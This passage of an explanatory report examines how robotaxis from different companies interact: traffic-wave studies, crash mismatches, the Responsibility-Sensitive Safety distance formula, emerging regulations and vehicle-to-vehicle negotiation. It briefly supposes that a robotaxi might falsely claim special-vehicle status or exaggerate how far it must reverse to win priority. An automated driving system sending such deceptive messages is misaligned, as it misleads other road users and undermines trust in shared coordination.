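In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of American universities tested whether a small share of automated cars could smooth rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, and expected them to make up only 1% to 3% of the traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one automated car with a suitable controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave on the open highway. Korbmacher and colleagues also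 credit a reinforcement-learning controller tested in the fleet with improving traffic flow.

The Tennessee test shows that a difference in style can help, but the researchers designed their controllers to smooth traffic, which robotaxi passengers don't pay for. All 100 cars were also the same model, so the test provides little evidence about mixed makes. More recent work on mixed lines of cars relies on theory and simulation. In *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one automated car stabilised a simulated line of 12 human-driven cars with differing behaviour.

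### What calm driving costs

A long following gap damps disturbances but takes up road space. If cars 5 metres long travel at 50 km/h with gaps of 1.5 seconds, one passes every 1.86 seconds, so the lane carries about 1,900 cars an hour. If one car in ten left a gap of 8.5 seconds, as Autoware typically did in the test described earlier, the lane would carry about 1,400.

If a fleet leaves long gaps, other drivers would probably fill some of them, which would restore capacity but create new disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in which seven cars with adaptive cruise control and lane-centring drove together for almost 500 km on public roads. Other drivers cut in so aggressively that the group had trouble staying together. When a car cuts in, the car behind it has a shorter gap and may brake to restore it. A fleet with long gaps could therefore calm traffic on an otherwise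 empty stretch but disturb it next to a fleet that looks for gaps to fill.

Cruise-control tests are relevant to robotaxis because any car that follows another has a gain, whatever software it runs. They also show that judging software by the comfort of one car can lead to instability. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability of commercial ACC largely to manufacturers' decision to favour smooth, comfortable driving and accept a slow response.

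But we can't infer the gain of a Waymo or a Tesla robotaxi from these tests. The ACC systems in the review couldn't anticipate what the car ahead would do, whereas an ADS may detect a queue further on and brake early, or change lanes. Robotaxis also do much of their driving on city streets, where traffic lights and junctions break up long lines of cars.

### Does human variety keep traffic stable?

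In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that uniform software makes traffic fragile and that the variability of human drivers protects it. They examined an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file on a highway in Hefei, China. Small disturbances died out and no stop-and-go wave formed. When the researchers simulated a line of identical adaptive cruise control cars, using settings that Gunter's team had estimated from a commercial system, six waves formed.

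In the calmest of four scenarios, both lines of cars averaged about 28 km/h. The simulated ACC cars spent 36% of the time below 5 km/h, compared with 0.3% for the human drivers, and used an estimated 4.7 times as much fuel.

This result agrees in direction with the road tests, but its size is hard to believe. The typical (root-mean-square) acceleration of the ACC cars was 6.2 metres per second squared in the calmest scenario and 8.5 in the roughest. The higher figure is close to the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road, and passengers would not tolerate it for long.

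The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of variety among drivers. Above a certain speed, typically around 24 km/h, the human drivers left disproportionately more room, while ACC cars kept roughly the same time gap at every speed. All 11 drivers in a separate test showed this pattern, although it began at speeds ranging from 14 to 34 km/h. A fleet of identical cars could copy the pattern, so the benefit might come from a better spacing rule rather than from differences between drivers. Simulating 25 copies of one human driver would help separate the two explanations.

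Human drivers don't always keep traffic stable either. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which 22 drivers started out evenly spaced on a circular track and created a jam without any obstacle.

### How a mismatch can end in a crash

Unexpected braking is dangerous when the driver behind is following closely. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when the first brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The second brakes just as hard, but 1.5 seconds later. While both are braking, the second car is 6 × 1.5 = 9 metres per second faster than the first. It needs a gap of 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is only 15 metres, it hits the first car at a relative speed of about 32 km/h.

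Two companies' cars could each be safe around cars from the same company but dangerous when mixed. Suppose company A's cars brake abruptly when they are unsure about an obstacle, but leave three-second gaps. Company B's cars leave one-second gaps, but brake gently, so a B car following another B car can make up for a late reaction by braking harder. The danger arises only when a B car follows an A car.

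A crash can also follow when one car offers a gap and another doesn't take it. For example, a car on a main road might slow to let another merge, but the merging car's planner accepts only longer gaps, so it slows too. The first car's planner interprets this as a refusal and speeds up, just as the merging car's planner accepts the gap. Any driver behind the first car has also had to brake for no obvious reason. At very low speeds, the same misunderstanding is more likely to end in a standoff than a crash.

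Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, found that expecting another road user to behave in a certain way and habitually violating traffic rules were both significant causes of crashes at intersections. They analyzed crashes between automated cars and other road users, so their findings support the idea that such expectations can cause crashes, but don't show that this happens between two companies' self-driving systems.

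Evasive moves can also conflict. Two cars approaching head-on will separate if each swerves to its own right, but they stay on a collision course if one swerves to its right and the other to its left. At 50 km/h each, they get about 28 metres closer every second, which leaves little time for a second attempt. The robotaxi encounters described earlier include no clear example of this, so the risk remains theoretical.

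### Rear-end crashes involving driverless cars

Unexpected braking is the most clearly documented problem on public roads. On 10 May 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its automated Toyota Highlanders braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of each. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024) records minor injuries in both crashes. The Highlanders were driving themselves, in daylight and in conditions that Zoox had designed the system to handle. The investigation covered an estimated 500 vehicles and also examined how the vehicles behaved around people at crosswalks.

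Larger collections of crash reports show that other vehicles often hit automated cars from behind. Li and colleagues examined 322 crashes in California between April 2018 and January 2024, each involving a car in autonomous mode and one other party. The automated car was most often damaged at the rear. More than half of the crashes happened on the approach to an intersection, and about three quarters caused only slight damage.

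We would expect this pattern if driverless cars stop earlier or more abruptly at junctions than people behind them anticipate. But human drivers also run into one another at junctions, so the number of rear-end crashes alone can't show that the automated car's style was responsible. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) describes a more useful comparison from earlier research, which found that automated cars were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than when a person was driving. Even that difference could partly reflect where and when people chose to take over.

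Cars that tend to get hit from behind can still have a good overall safety record. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. For the same reason, it isn't possible to compare how often each company's cars get hit from behind.

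These records concern a mismatch between driverless cars and people, because motorcyclists hit the two Zoox vehicles and humans were almost certainly driving nearly all the vehicles that ran into automated cars in California. A driverless follower might avoid many of these crashes by reacting sooner. In the example above, a car that reacted in half a second would need a gap of only 7.5 metres. But a company that relied on quick reactions might also let its cars follow more closely, which would remove the extra safety margin.

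Crash data from driver-assistance systems don't fill this gap, because a person is supervising the car and a late reaction may be the person's, the software's or both. The national records that Palit and colleagues analysed combine these crashes with those involving driverless cars, and Tesla reported the most crashes.

### Does variety itself raise the risk?

Extreme driving seems to cause more of the risk than variety in driving styles does, although few studies separate the two. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* put four automated cars among 18 simulated human drivers at a highway entrance or exit. The aggressive drivers aimed for half-second gaps and ignored whether a lane change slowed others down. The conservative drivers aimed for three-second gaps and gave others' progress as much weight as their own.

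For one of the automated systems in the comparison, the results were:

| Surrounding drivers | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 14.8% | 341 m |
| **Moderate** | 9.4% | 328 m |
| **Conservative** | 1.1% | 267 m |

Crashes were about 13 times as common among aggressive drivers as among conservative ones, while cars travelled 28% further. The researchers' own system had fewer crashes. But their aggressive drivers were extreme, because they would change lanes even if the car behind had to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can brake.

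The researchers also trained their automated cars among one kind of driver and tested them among another. Cars trained among conservative drivers did worst among aggressive ones. The researchers believe these cars had learned to rely on others to make room. Training among moderate drivers, or a random mixture of all three kinds, produced more adaptable cars. A mismatch between training and real traffic can therefore raise the risk even if all the drivers on the road share a style.

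These results don't isolate the effect of variety. Doing that would require the comparison between mixed and matched traffic suggested earlier. The three crash rates in the table average 8.4%, so variety adds risk only if an equal mix of the three kinds of driver produces crashes in more than 8.4% of runs.

The answer probably depends on the kind of encounter. The table below compares two simple cases. In the first, two cars meet at a narrow street, where bold cars go 40% of the time and timid ones 10%. In the second, one car follows another, using the braking and following habits of companies A and B:

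| Dangerous outcome | All cars of one style | All cars of the other style | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cars go at a narrow street** | 16% (bold) | 1% (timid) | 6.25% |
| **Close follower behind an abrupt braker** | 0% (company A) | 0% (company B) | 25% |

On the narrow street, mixing styles does no harm, because both cars would also go 6.25% of the time if every car had the same medium boldness of 25%. In the line of traffic, the dangerous pairing occurs only when the two styles mix. It is most common when the fleets are equal in size, and it would disappear if either company changed its cars' braking or following distance to suit the other's.

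In the Tartu simulation described earlier, careless cars had far more than their share of collisions, which also suggests that the problem was reckless driving rather than a mismatch between two reasonable styles. But those cars had trained together, so they had a chance to learn how to handle one another's braking and following habits, which cars from two different companies would not have had.

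## Can common safety rules and regulation make different systems compatible?

Common safety rules can stop cars with different driving styles from hitting each other if every company makes the same assumptions about what other cars might do. These rules do much less to settle who goes first. Current laws mostly require each system to be safe and obey traffic law, and none of the main ones appears to require companies to test their systems against each other's.

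### A shared rule for following distance

The best-known set of common rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. They started from five rules:

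1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Don't be reckless when moving in front of another car.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where other road users may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars," which proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), argues that road testing alone can't prove a car safe. It estimates that showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. No company could repeat that for every update to a rival's software. A car that follows RSS instead keeps enough room to cope with anything another car can reasonably be expected to do, whoever built it.

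For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another car going the same way is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2m

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it starts to brake, assuming it accelerates at the maximum allowed rate until then. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap needed. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

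The table applies the formula to two cars, A and B, each following a leader at 15 metres per second (54 km/h):

| Symbol | Meaning | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
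| b | Braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| m | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| **d** | **Minimum safe distance** | **43 m** | **15 m** |

For car A, the terms are 15 + 1.5 + 40.5 − 14.1 = 42.9 metres. For car B, they are 7.5 + 0.3 + 21.3 − 14.1 = 15.0 metres.

Both cars obey the same rule, but A leaves a gap of 2.9 seconds and B leaves 1 second. If every car were 5 metres long and kept its minimum distance, a lane of A cars would carry about 1,100 cars an hour and a lane of B cars about 2,700. RSS therefore allows different driving styles, but B can follow this closely only if it responds quickly and has strong brakes.

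This removes the danger described in the previous section, where a car following closely hit one that braked abruptly. If A brakes at up to 8 m/s², a B car 15 metres behind can still stop in time. B needs no information about why A braked or how A's planner works.

When the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car has its response time to react. It must then brake at b or harder, or stay stopped if it has already stopped, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than m or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for following in a lane.

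The rule also works when several cars are nearby. A car can calculate the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration and obey the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If the front car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to speed up and brake at the same time when the car ahead of it braked.

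### When companies make different assumptions

The guarantee fails if the companies disagree about m. Suppose company B assumes that cars ahead never brake harder than 6 m/s², rather than 8. Its minimum following distance falls from 15 metres to 10.3. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and B's car responds as slowly as B's own values allow, it hits the stopped leader at about 27 km/h, even though both cars did what their own engineers consider safe.

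IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, only partly addresses this problem. It lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that developers must include in a safety model for an ADS in a set of common situations. For a vehicle following another car, for example, the model must include a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. But the standard doesn't require RSS, and it leaves the value of that limit to developers and regulators. Two companies could both follow the standard while one assumed a limit of 6 m/s² and the other 8 m/s².

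Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set such values, because they determine what every driver is entitled to expect of the others. With a higher m, the guarantee covers more cases but requires longer gaps. If a car had to assume that the one ahead could stop instantly, A's minimum distance would rise to 57 metres and B's to 29.

A regulator could fix m, the hardest braking expected of the front car, without making all cars drive alike. The rear car's response time and braking describe its own abilities, so they can reasonably differ between companies. But m is an expectation about another car, and it is useful only if that car brakes no harder than m.

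Keeping to an agreed braking limit could sometimes be difficult. If a child runs out, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² should surely do so, even if the limit is 8 m/s². A B car 15 metres behind would then be 2.8 metres too close in the worst case. RSS's fifth rule doesn't fully resolve this, because the front car would avoid one crash at the risk of causing another.

Differences in the other values can also cause disputes about cutting in. Suppose A is following the leader at its minimum distance of 43 metres, and B moves into the gap 15 metres behind the leader. Allowing for B's length, that leaves 23 metres between B and A. This is more than the 15 metres a B car would need, but it is dangerous by A's values, so A has to brake. If each company judged recklessness by its own values, B's engineers would call the manoeuvre safe and A's would call it reckless.

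A would end up 20 metres further back, which delays its passengers by 1.3 seconds. B cars could do this repeatedly without a crash. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and argues that the boundary depends on what a particular society accepts. The formula can enforce a boundary once someone has chosen the parameter values, but it can't show which company's values are fair.

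### Why a world without crashes could still have standoffs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules they propose, an outcome they call "utopia". This follows from their assumptions, but people will not all follow the rules, and even a fleet that does will sometimes misperceive the road. In 2007, for example, MIT's car treated Cornell's slow-moving car as a static object. A planner that applies the rules correctly can still crash if it is wrong about what is around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate part of their design.

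The larger limitation is that avoiding a crash doesn't ensure that either car gets through when two driverless cars meet on a narrow street. RSS has a separate formula for cars heading towards each other, which adds their stopping distances. If both cars are travelling at 5 metres per second, have B's response time and acceleration, and brake at 4 m/s², they need 14.5 metres between them. Once they are closer than that, both must brake.

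When both cars have stopped, the same formula gives a minimum distance of 0.75 metres. They can creep towards each other until they are that far apart, but then neither may go forward, so they are deadlocked even though both have obeyed the formula. One of them has to reverse, but a limit on collisions doesn't determine which.

Under the rule that right of way is given, not taken, a car with priority still shouldn't drive into one that fails to yield. This is a good safeguard against crashes, but it doesn't break the deadlock if two cars each wait for the other to give way.

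Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) was designed to avoid rules so defensive that a car could never change lanes if doing so affected anyone else, because such a car would block traffic. Avoiding these rules removes only one cause of standoffs.

### The new UN regulation

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum voted on 24 June 2026 for the first worldwide rules for driverless cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) quotes the forum's parent body as saying the rules will prevent fragmented national approaches.

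The rules come in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members of a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, so a driverless car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition.

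The 1958 version was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The Korea Herald reports 62 members, so 13 objections would stop it. No member voted against the draft in June.

The rules mostly specify what manufacturers must demonstrate, not how their cars must drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after launch. The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical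 performance limits.

The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by another law firm, Shoosmiths. This gives rival companies a common reference point but still allows different driving styles, since such a driver might wait either two or six seconds at a narrow stretch of road.

The requirement that comes closest to covering standoffs prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a British proposal to clarify it. The proposal would allow an ADS to make others adjust their speed, for example by joining from a slip road or waiting to turn. A car that blocked a street for ten minutes would presumably break the requirement. But if two companies' cars blocked each other, each company could argue that the other's car caused the disruption.

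The requirement is even less likely to stop one fleet from repeatedly gaining a second or two by delaying another's cars. Making another driver slow down is part of normal traffic, and the regulation doesn't specify how often is too often.

Tests would not necessarily include rival systems either. According to the same website, the European Commission proposed guidance that tests should cover a broad enough range of real behaviour by other road users. In Austin, that could reasonably include Waymos, Zooxes and Teslas, but the proposal doesn't single out driverless cars. The working group also postponed dealing with connectivity and external signals to other road users.

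The data requirements may be more useful. Sidley reports that each vehicle must store safety-related data and make it available in standard formats, with information to help investigators interpret it. After a collision between two companies' cars, investigators could compare the two records, much as the MIT and Cornell engineers did. But monitoring focuses on safety-relevant events, so a standoff that endangered nobody might go unreported.

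The UN has regulated driving style more precisely in Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It requires a gap of at least 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Car B, with its 1-second gap at 54 km/h, would not comply, however good its brakes. The newer rules cover far more situations, so setting similar numerical limits for every manoeuvre would be much harder.

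### What national and state laws require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark as the UN. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To gain authorisation, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

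The Act has no separate test for how different companies' cars interact, but it creates inspectors who can investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. They would be well placed to find a fault that arises from the combination of two systems, whereas a court or an insurer would tend to look for the one at fault.

Rule 155 of Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to vehicles coming uphill whenever they can, and to reverse to a passing place if necessary. Two companies that programmed this rule into their cars would agree on which car should reverse on a hill, but they could still disagree about level ground.

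The European Union adopted its own approval rules before the UN did. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they require evidence that an ADS poses no unreasonable risk to other road users, and they set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, criticised a draft of these rules because a road test might never produce the situation an examiner needs to see. ETSC wanted track tests designed to show whether a car anticipates what others will do. A rival's car would fit naturally into such tests, although ETSC didn't propose including one.

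In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Sidley noted in March 2026 that no federal regulation covered ADS safety. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which concern equipment more than behaviour. NHTSA has been working out how the standards apply to vehicles without conventional controls, and its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reports examining 81 of them. A steering wheel requirement may be a serious problem for a Zoox, but changing it won't make the Zoox's driving more compatible with a Waymo's.

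NHTSA can investigate a driving system and seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. The recalls described earlier show that such defects can include driving behaviour, but a car that waits too long for a rival company's car may not create that kind of risk.

In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the UN draft and on how it might relate to future American rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so a ban on "unreasonable" disruption would fit badly. A formula like the one in RSS would fit better, because testers can measure whether a car kept 15 metres away. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

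California licenses driverless cars through its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. Manufacturers must certify that their vehicles can obey traffic law. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. This makes violations easier to count, but it doesn't affect a car that is pushy or slow to move without breaking a rule.

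Section 21661 of California's Vehicle Code covers one version of the narrow-street problem. When two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for both to pass, the driver going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up. On many San Francisco streets, this rule should determine which vehicle reverses when a Waymo meets a Zoox, provided that both follow it, detect the slope, and classify the street as too narrow.

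Texas requires companies to certify that their driverless vehicles can comply with traffic laws. The state's motor vehicle department can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Texas bars its cities from regulating how automated vehicles operate, so Austin can't require Waymo, Zoox and Tesla to agree on a rule for its narrow streets, even though their cars meet most often in that city.

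China is preparing the most detailed national standard. Beijing Daily's *全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that a mandatory standard for ADSs was complete and awaiting approval. The standard covers the main content of the UN rules and adds standardised test scenarios and finer requirements for Level 4 systems and for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If every company's car has to pass the same scenarios, regulators could compare the cars' driving styles directly. But cars that pass when tested one at a time could still get stuck when they meet each other.

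| Rules | Driving style | Meetings between driverless cars | Tests against another company's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN regulation** | General duties, including not disrupting traffic unreasonably | No special rule apparent | No explicit requirement apparent |
| **UK Act** | Standard of a careful and competent driver | No special rule, but inspectors could investigate | No requirement |
| **US federal law** | Only if behaviour amounts to a safety defect | No special rule | No requirement |
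| **California** | Traffic law, including who reverses on a slope | Same rules as for human drivers | No requirement apparent |
| **Texas** | Traffic law | Same rules as for human drivers | No requirement apparent |
| **China's draft standard** | More detailed requirements than the UN's | No special rule reported | Common scenarios, but no reported test with a rival |

### The case for a uniform driving code

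Regulators could go further and write a single set of rules for how every driverless car should behave. The strongest reason to do this is that many conventions are arbitrary. Choosing one rule for which car reverses on a narrow street, for example, would have few drawbacks and would prevent deadlocks in which both cars wait.

A code could also stop the bolder company's cars from always going first. In the game of chicken described earlier, that could happen because the other fleet had more to lose from a crash. If the code gave priority according to the cars' positions, each fleet would sometimes go first and sometimes wait. Pushing in would also violate the code, so investigators could count how often it happened.

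Common rules might also make the cars easier for people to predict, because pedestrians and human drivers would have to learn one set of habits instead of a different set for each company or each of Tesla's selectable profiles.

Five AI, a British developer, proposed a "Digital Highway Code" along these lines. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland thought such a code might be desirable but would be extremely difficult to produce. In a more modest step, Singapore's technical guidance identifies traffic rules that don't suit automated cars, such as checking the rear-view mirror before changing lanes, and makes some others precise enough for software.

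### The case against a uniform code

Even ordinary traffic law is difficult to translate into software. Motional and Kontrol, a company that converts traffic rules into code, independently translated the same two Nevada laws. Motional's engineers looked for the purpose of each law and produced broader, stricter rules, while Kontrol's engineers kept closely to the text.

One seemingly simple law requires drivers to signal for at least 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and 300 feet elsewhere. Motional drew on other sources to add a maximum distance, but Kontrol didn't. The law can also clash with another Nevada rule, which allows a car to travel no more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left, so outside those districts a driver already in that lane can't signal for 300 feet before the turn.

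The other law required drivers to yield at junctions but didn't define yielding. One engineer might program a car to wait until the other has left the whole junction, while another might let it go as soon as their paths no longer cross. Suppose the junction is 20 metres across, the crossing car is 5 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second, and the area where the paths overlap ends 10 metres into the junction. The crossing car clears that area 1.5 seconds after entering the junction and clears the whole junction after 2.5 seconds, so two companies' cars could both obey the law and still move off a second apart.

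This experiment also supports having a code, because it shows how much room existing law leaves for incompatible interpretations. But it suggests that regulators would have to write the code as mathematics, test it and specify which rule takes priority when two conflict, rather than just publish a clearer version of the traffic code.

Local customs also complicate common rules. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting to turn left often go first when the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them. A national code that made no allowance for this custom could cause driverless cars to obstruct traffic there, but allowing it everywhere would be dangerous in cities where drivers don't expect it. The UN's system of mutual recognition makes this problem more pressing, because approval in one country can carry over to another where drivers don't share the habits behind the car's driving style. Regulators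 could let cities adjust the code, but cars would then need to switch rules at city limits.

Detailed rules can also hold back better systems. If a code required every car to leave A's 43 metres, B's faster response and stronger brakes would not benefit traffic. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, gave the UN draft's focus on performance over prescription as a reason to welcome it (AAMVA, 2026). The European Transport Safety Council, by contrast, wants authorities to set acceptable safety levels. Under either approach, systems could share a value of m and still keep different following distances.

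A code might also favour whoever helps to write it. If regulators based it on the habits of the largest fleet, the company running that fleet would have little to change, while its rivals would have to retrain their cars. Pedestrians and cyclists would find it harder to argue for rules that suited them because they would have less engineering expertise.

The most serious objection to common rules may be that one mistake in them would affect every car. Suppose four companies' systems each have a 1% chance a year of a fault that stops the whole fleet. The chance that all four fleets stop in the same year is 1 in 100 million if the faults are independent, but 1 in 100 if the fault is in a rule that all four follow.

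Something similar happened within one company in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and many Waymos stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that these requests had piled up. If a national code had required every company to seek confirmation in the same way, other fleets could have stopped too.

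This objection is much stronger against a code for all driving than against a few rules about who goes first. A bad braking assumption could cause crashes in every fleet on the same icy morning, while a poorly chosen rule about which car reverses would mostly make some cars back up further than necessary.

Even a narrow rule would need to work when two cars are almost tied and their measurements disagree about which has priority, as in the simulated corridor described earlier. A code could avoid such ties by assigning each narrow street a priority direction that every company stored in its maps. Cities already do this for human drivers at some narrow bridges, with a sign telling one side to yield to oncoming traffic. A sign would also work when a driverless car met a human driver. But a line of parked cars can create a new narrow stretch every evening, and the city may not have put a sign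 there.

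## Can cars signal to, or adapt to, a driver they do not know?

Two unfamiliar cars can coordinate by exchanging radio messages or by adapting to each other's movements. Standards for negotiating a manoeuvre by radio already exist, but rival robotaxis don't appear to use them. Adapting to movement needs no equipment in the other car, and in simulation one adaptive car was enough to settle who went first. But a car that adapts to everyone will also give way to one that never yields.

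### How two cars agree on a manoeuvre by radio

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes in its J3216 standard. A car can share its status, share its intentions, seek agreement on a joint plan, or follow instructions from an authority such as a road operator. J3216 only defines these terms. According to *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023), another SAE standard, J3186, describes how vehicles negotiate a manoeuvre, and the European standards body ETSI has been working on a version in which cars share their planned and preferred paths.

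Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated the SAE procedure for a car that wants to change lanes when another car is in the way:

1. Every car broadcasts its planned path at least once a second, and sooner if the plan changes significantly.
2. The car that wants to move checks that the lane change would work if the other car braked gently for one second. It then sends a request every 100 milliseconds.
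3. The other car responds. If no response arrives within a second, the first car gives up.
4. The first car changes lanes, sending a confirmation every 100 milliseconds. It abandons the attempt if it runs more than three seconds over its original estimate.

*V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) adds the rules for larger groups. The manoeuvre starts only if every participant accepts, and a single refusal ends the negotiation. Any participant can cancel partway through, for example because of a flat tyre. The manoeuvre is complete once every participant has acknowledged finishing its part.

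Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested in simulation how much it helps cars to share their planned paths before making a request. When cars assumed that their neighbours would hold a constant speed, 57% of coordinated lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in heavier traffic. When cars shared their plans, 85% and 79% succeeded. The gain for real robotaxis would probably be smaller, because an ADS predicts other cars far better than a constant-speed rule does. The simulated plans were also almost perfectly accurate, because the researchers computed them with the same models that moved the cars.

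The simulation leaves out the hardest part of the narrow street, which is that each car is better off if the other one reverses. Car A can propose that car B reverse, and B can refuse and propose the opposite, so the companies still need a rule for which proposal to accept. They could agree, for instance, that the car with the shorter distance to reverse must accept the other's proposal.

### Why rival robotaxis don't yet negotiate

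Experts have long expected cooperative driving. *Cooperative Mobility Systems and Automated Driving*, Voege and Zhivov's summary of a 2016 roundtable, already described a clear trend towards it. In 2023, *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* still described deployment as some way off, although radio warnings to human drivers were spreading in China. In 2025, ETSI was still discussing whether to include planned paths in its manoeuvre messages, according to Molina-Masegosa and colleagues. As of late 2026, no robotaxi company appears to have announced that its cars negotiate with a rival's, which is consistent with the Chinese report that the three brands in Austin can't communicate.

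The usual explanation is that too few cars have the equipment. If 10% of cars have it, only 1% of random meetings are between two equipped cars. But this is a weak excuse for robotaxi companies, because Waymo and Tesla could cover every meeting between their fleets by equipping only their own cars.

Trust is a bigger obstacle. A digital signature can prove which car sent a message, but not that the message is true. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* notes that special vehicles don't have to negotiate, so a car that falsely claimed this status could clear its path. A robotaxi company probably wouldn't risk such an obvious lie, but its cars might exaggerate how far they would have to reverse.

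Radio delay matters less. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives delays of 1 to 100 milliseconds for the main technologies. Even at 100 milliseconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres before the message arrives. But it moves 14 metres during the one second the SAE procedure allows for a reply, so cars need to start negotiating before they reach the point of conflict.

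Cars must also interpret messages the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that one car may describe its surroundings as boxes around objects while another uses a grid of occupied spaces. That mismatch is easy to notice. Problems are harder to detect when two cars exchange the internal outputs of neural networks that have the same design but slightly different training data, because the software keeps running even though the combined result is wrong.

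### Would plain language solve the problem?

Gao and colleagues propose that cars send each other messages in ordinary language. For example, a car could report that it is slowing because a cyclist looks unsteady. This message takes less than 100 bytes, and any car with a suitable language model could interpret it, whatever its sensors. Gao and colleagues argue for the idea but don't test it in an experiment. In response to the objection that language is vague, they suggest that cars include exact distances where they matter, but they mostly leave the problem of fake messages to future research.

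The best evidence for the idea comes from simulations. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *CoLMDriver*, cars on conflicting routes take turns to speak. Software on one of the cars then scores their plan for agreement, safety and efficiency, and its criticisms go into the next round. The researchers ran 92 tests with two to eight cars and compared the system with one that followed rules based on traffic norms:

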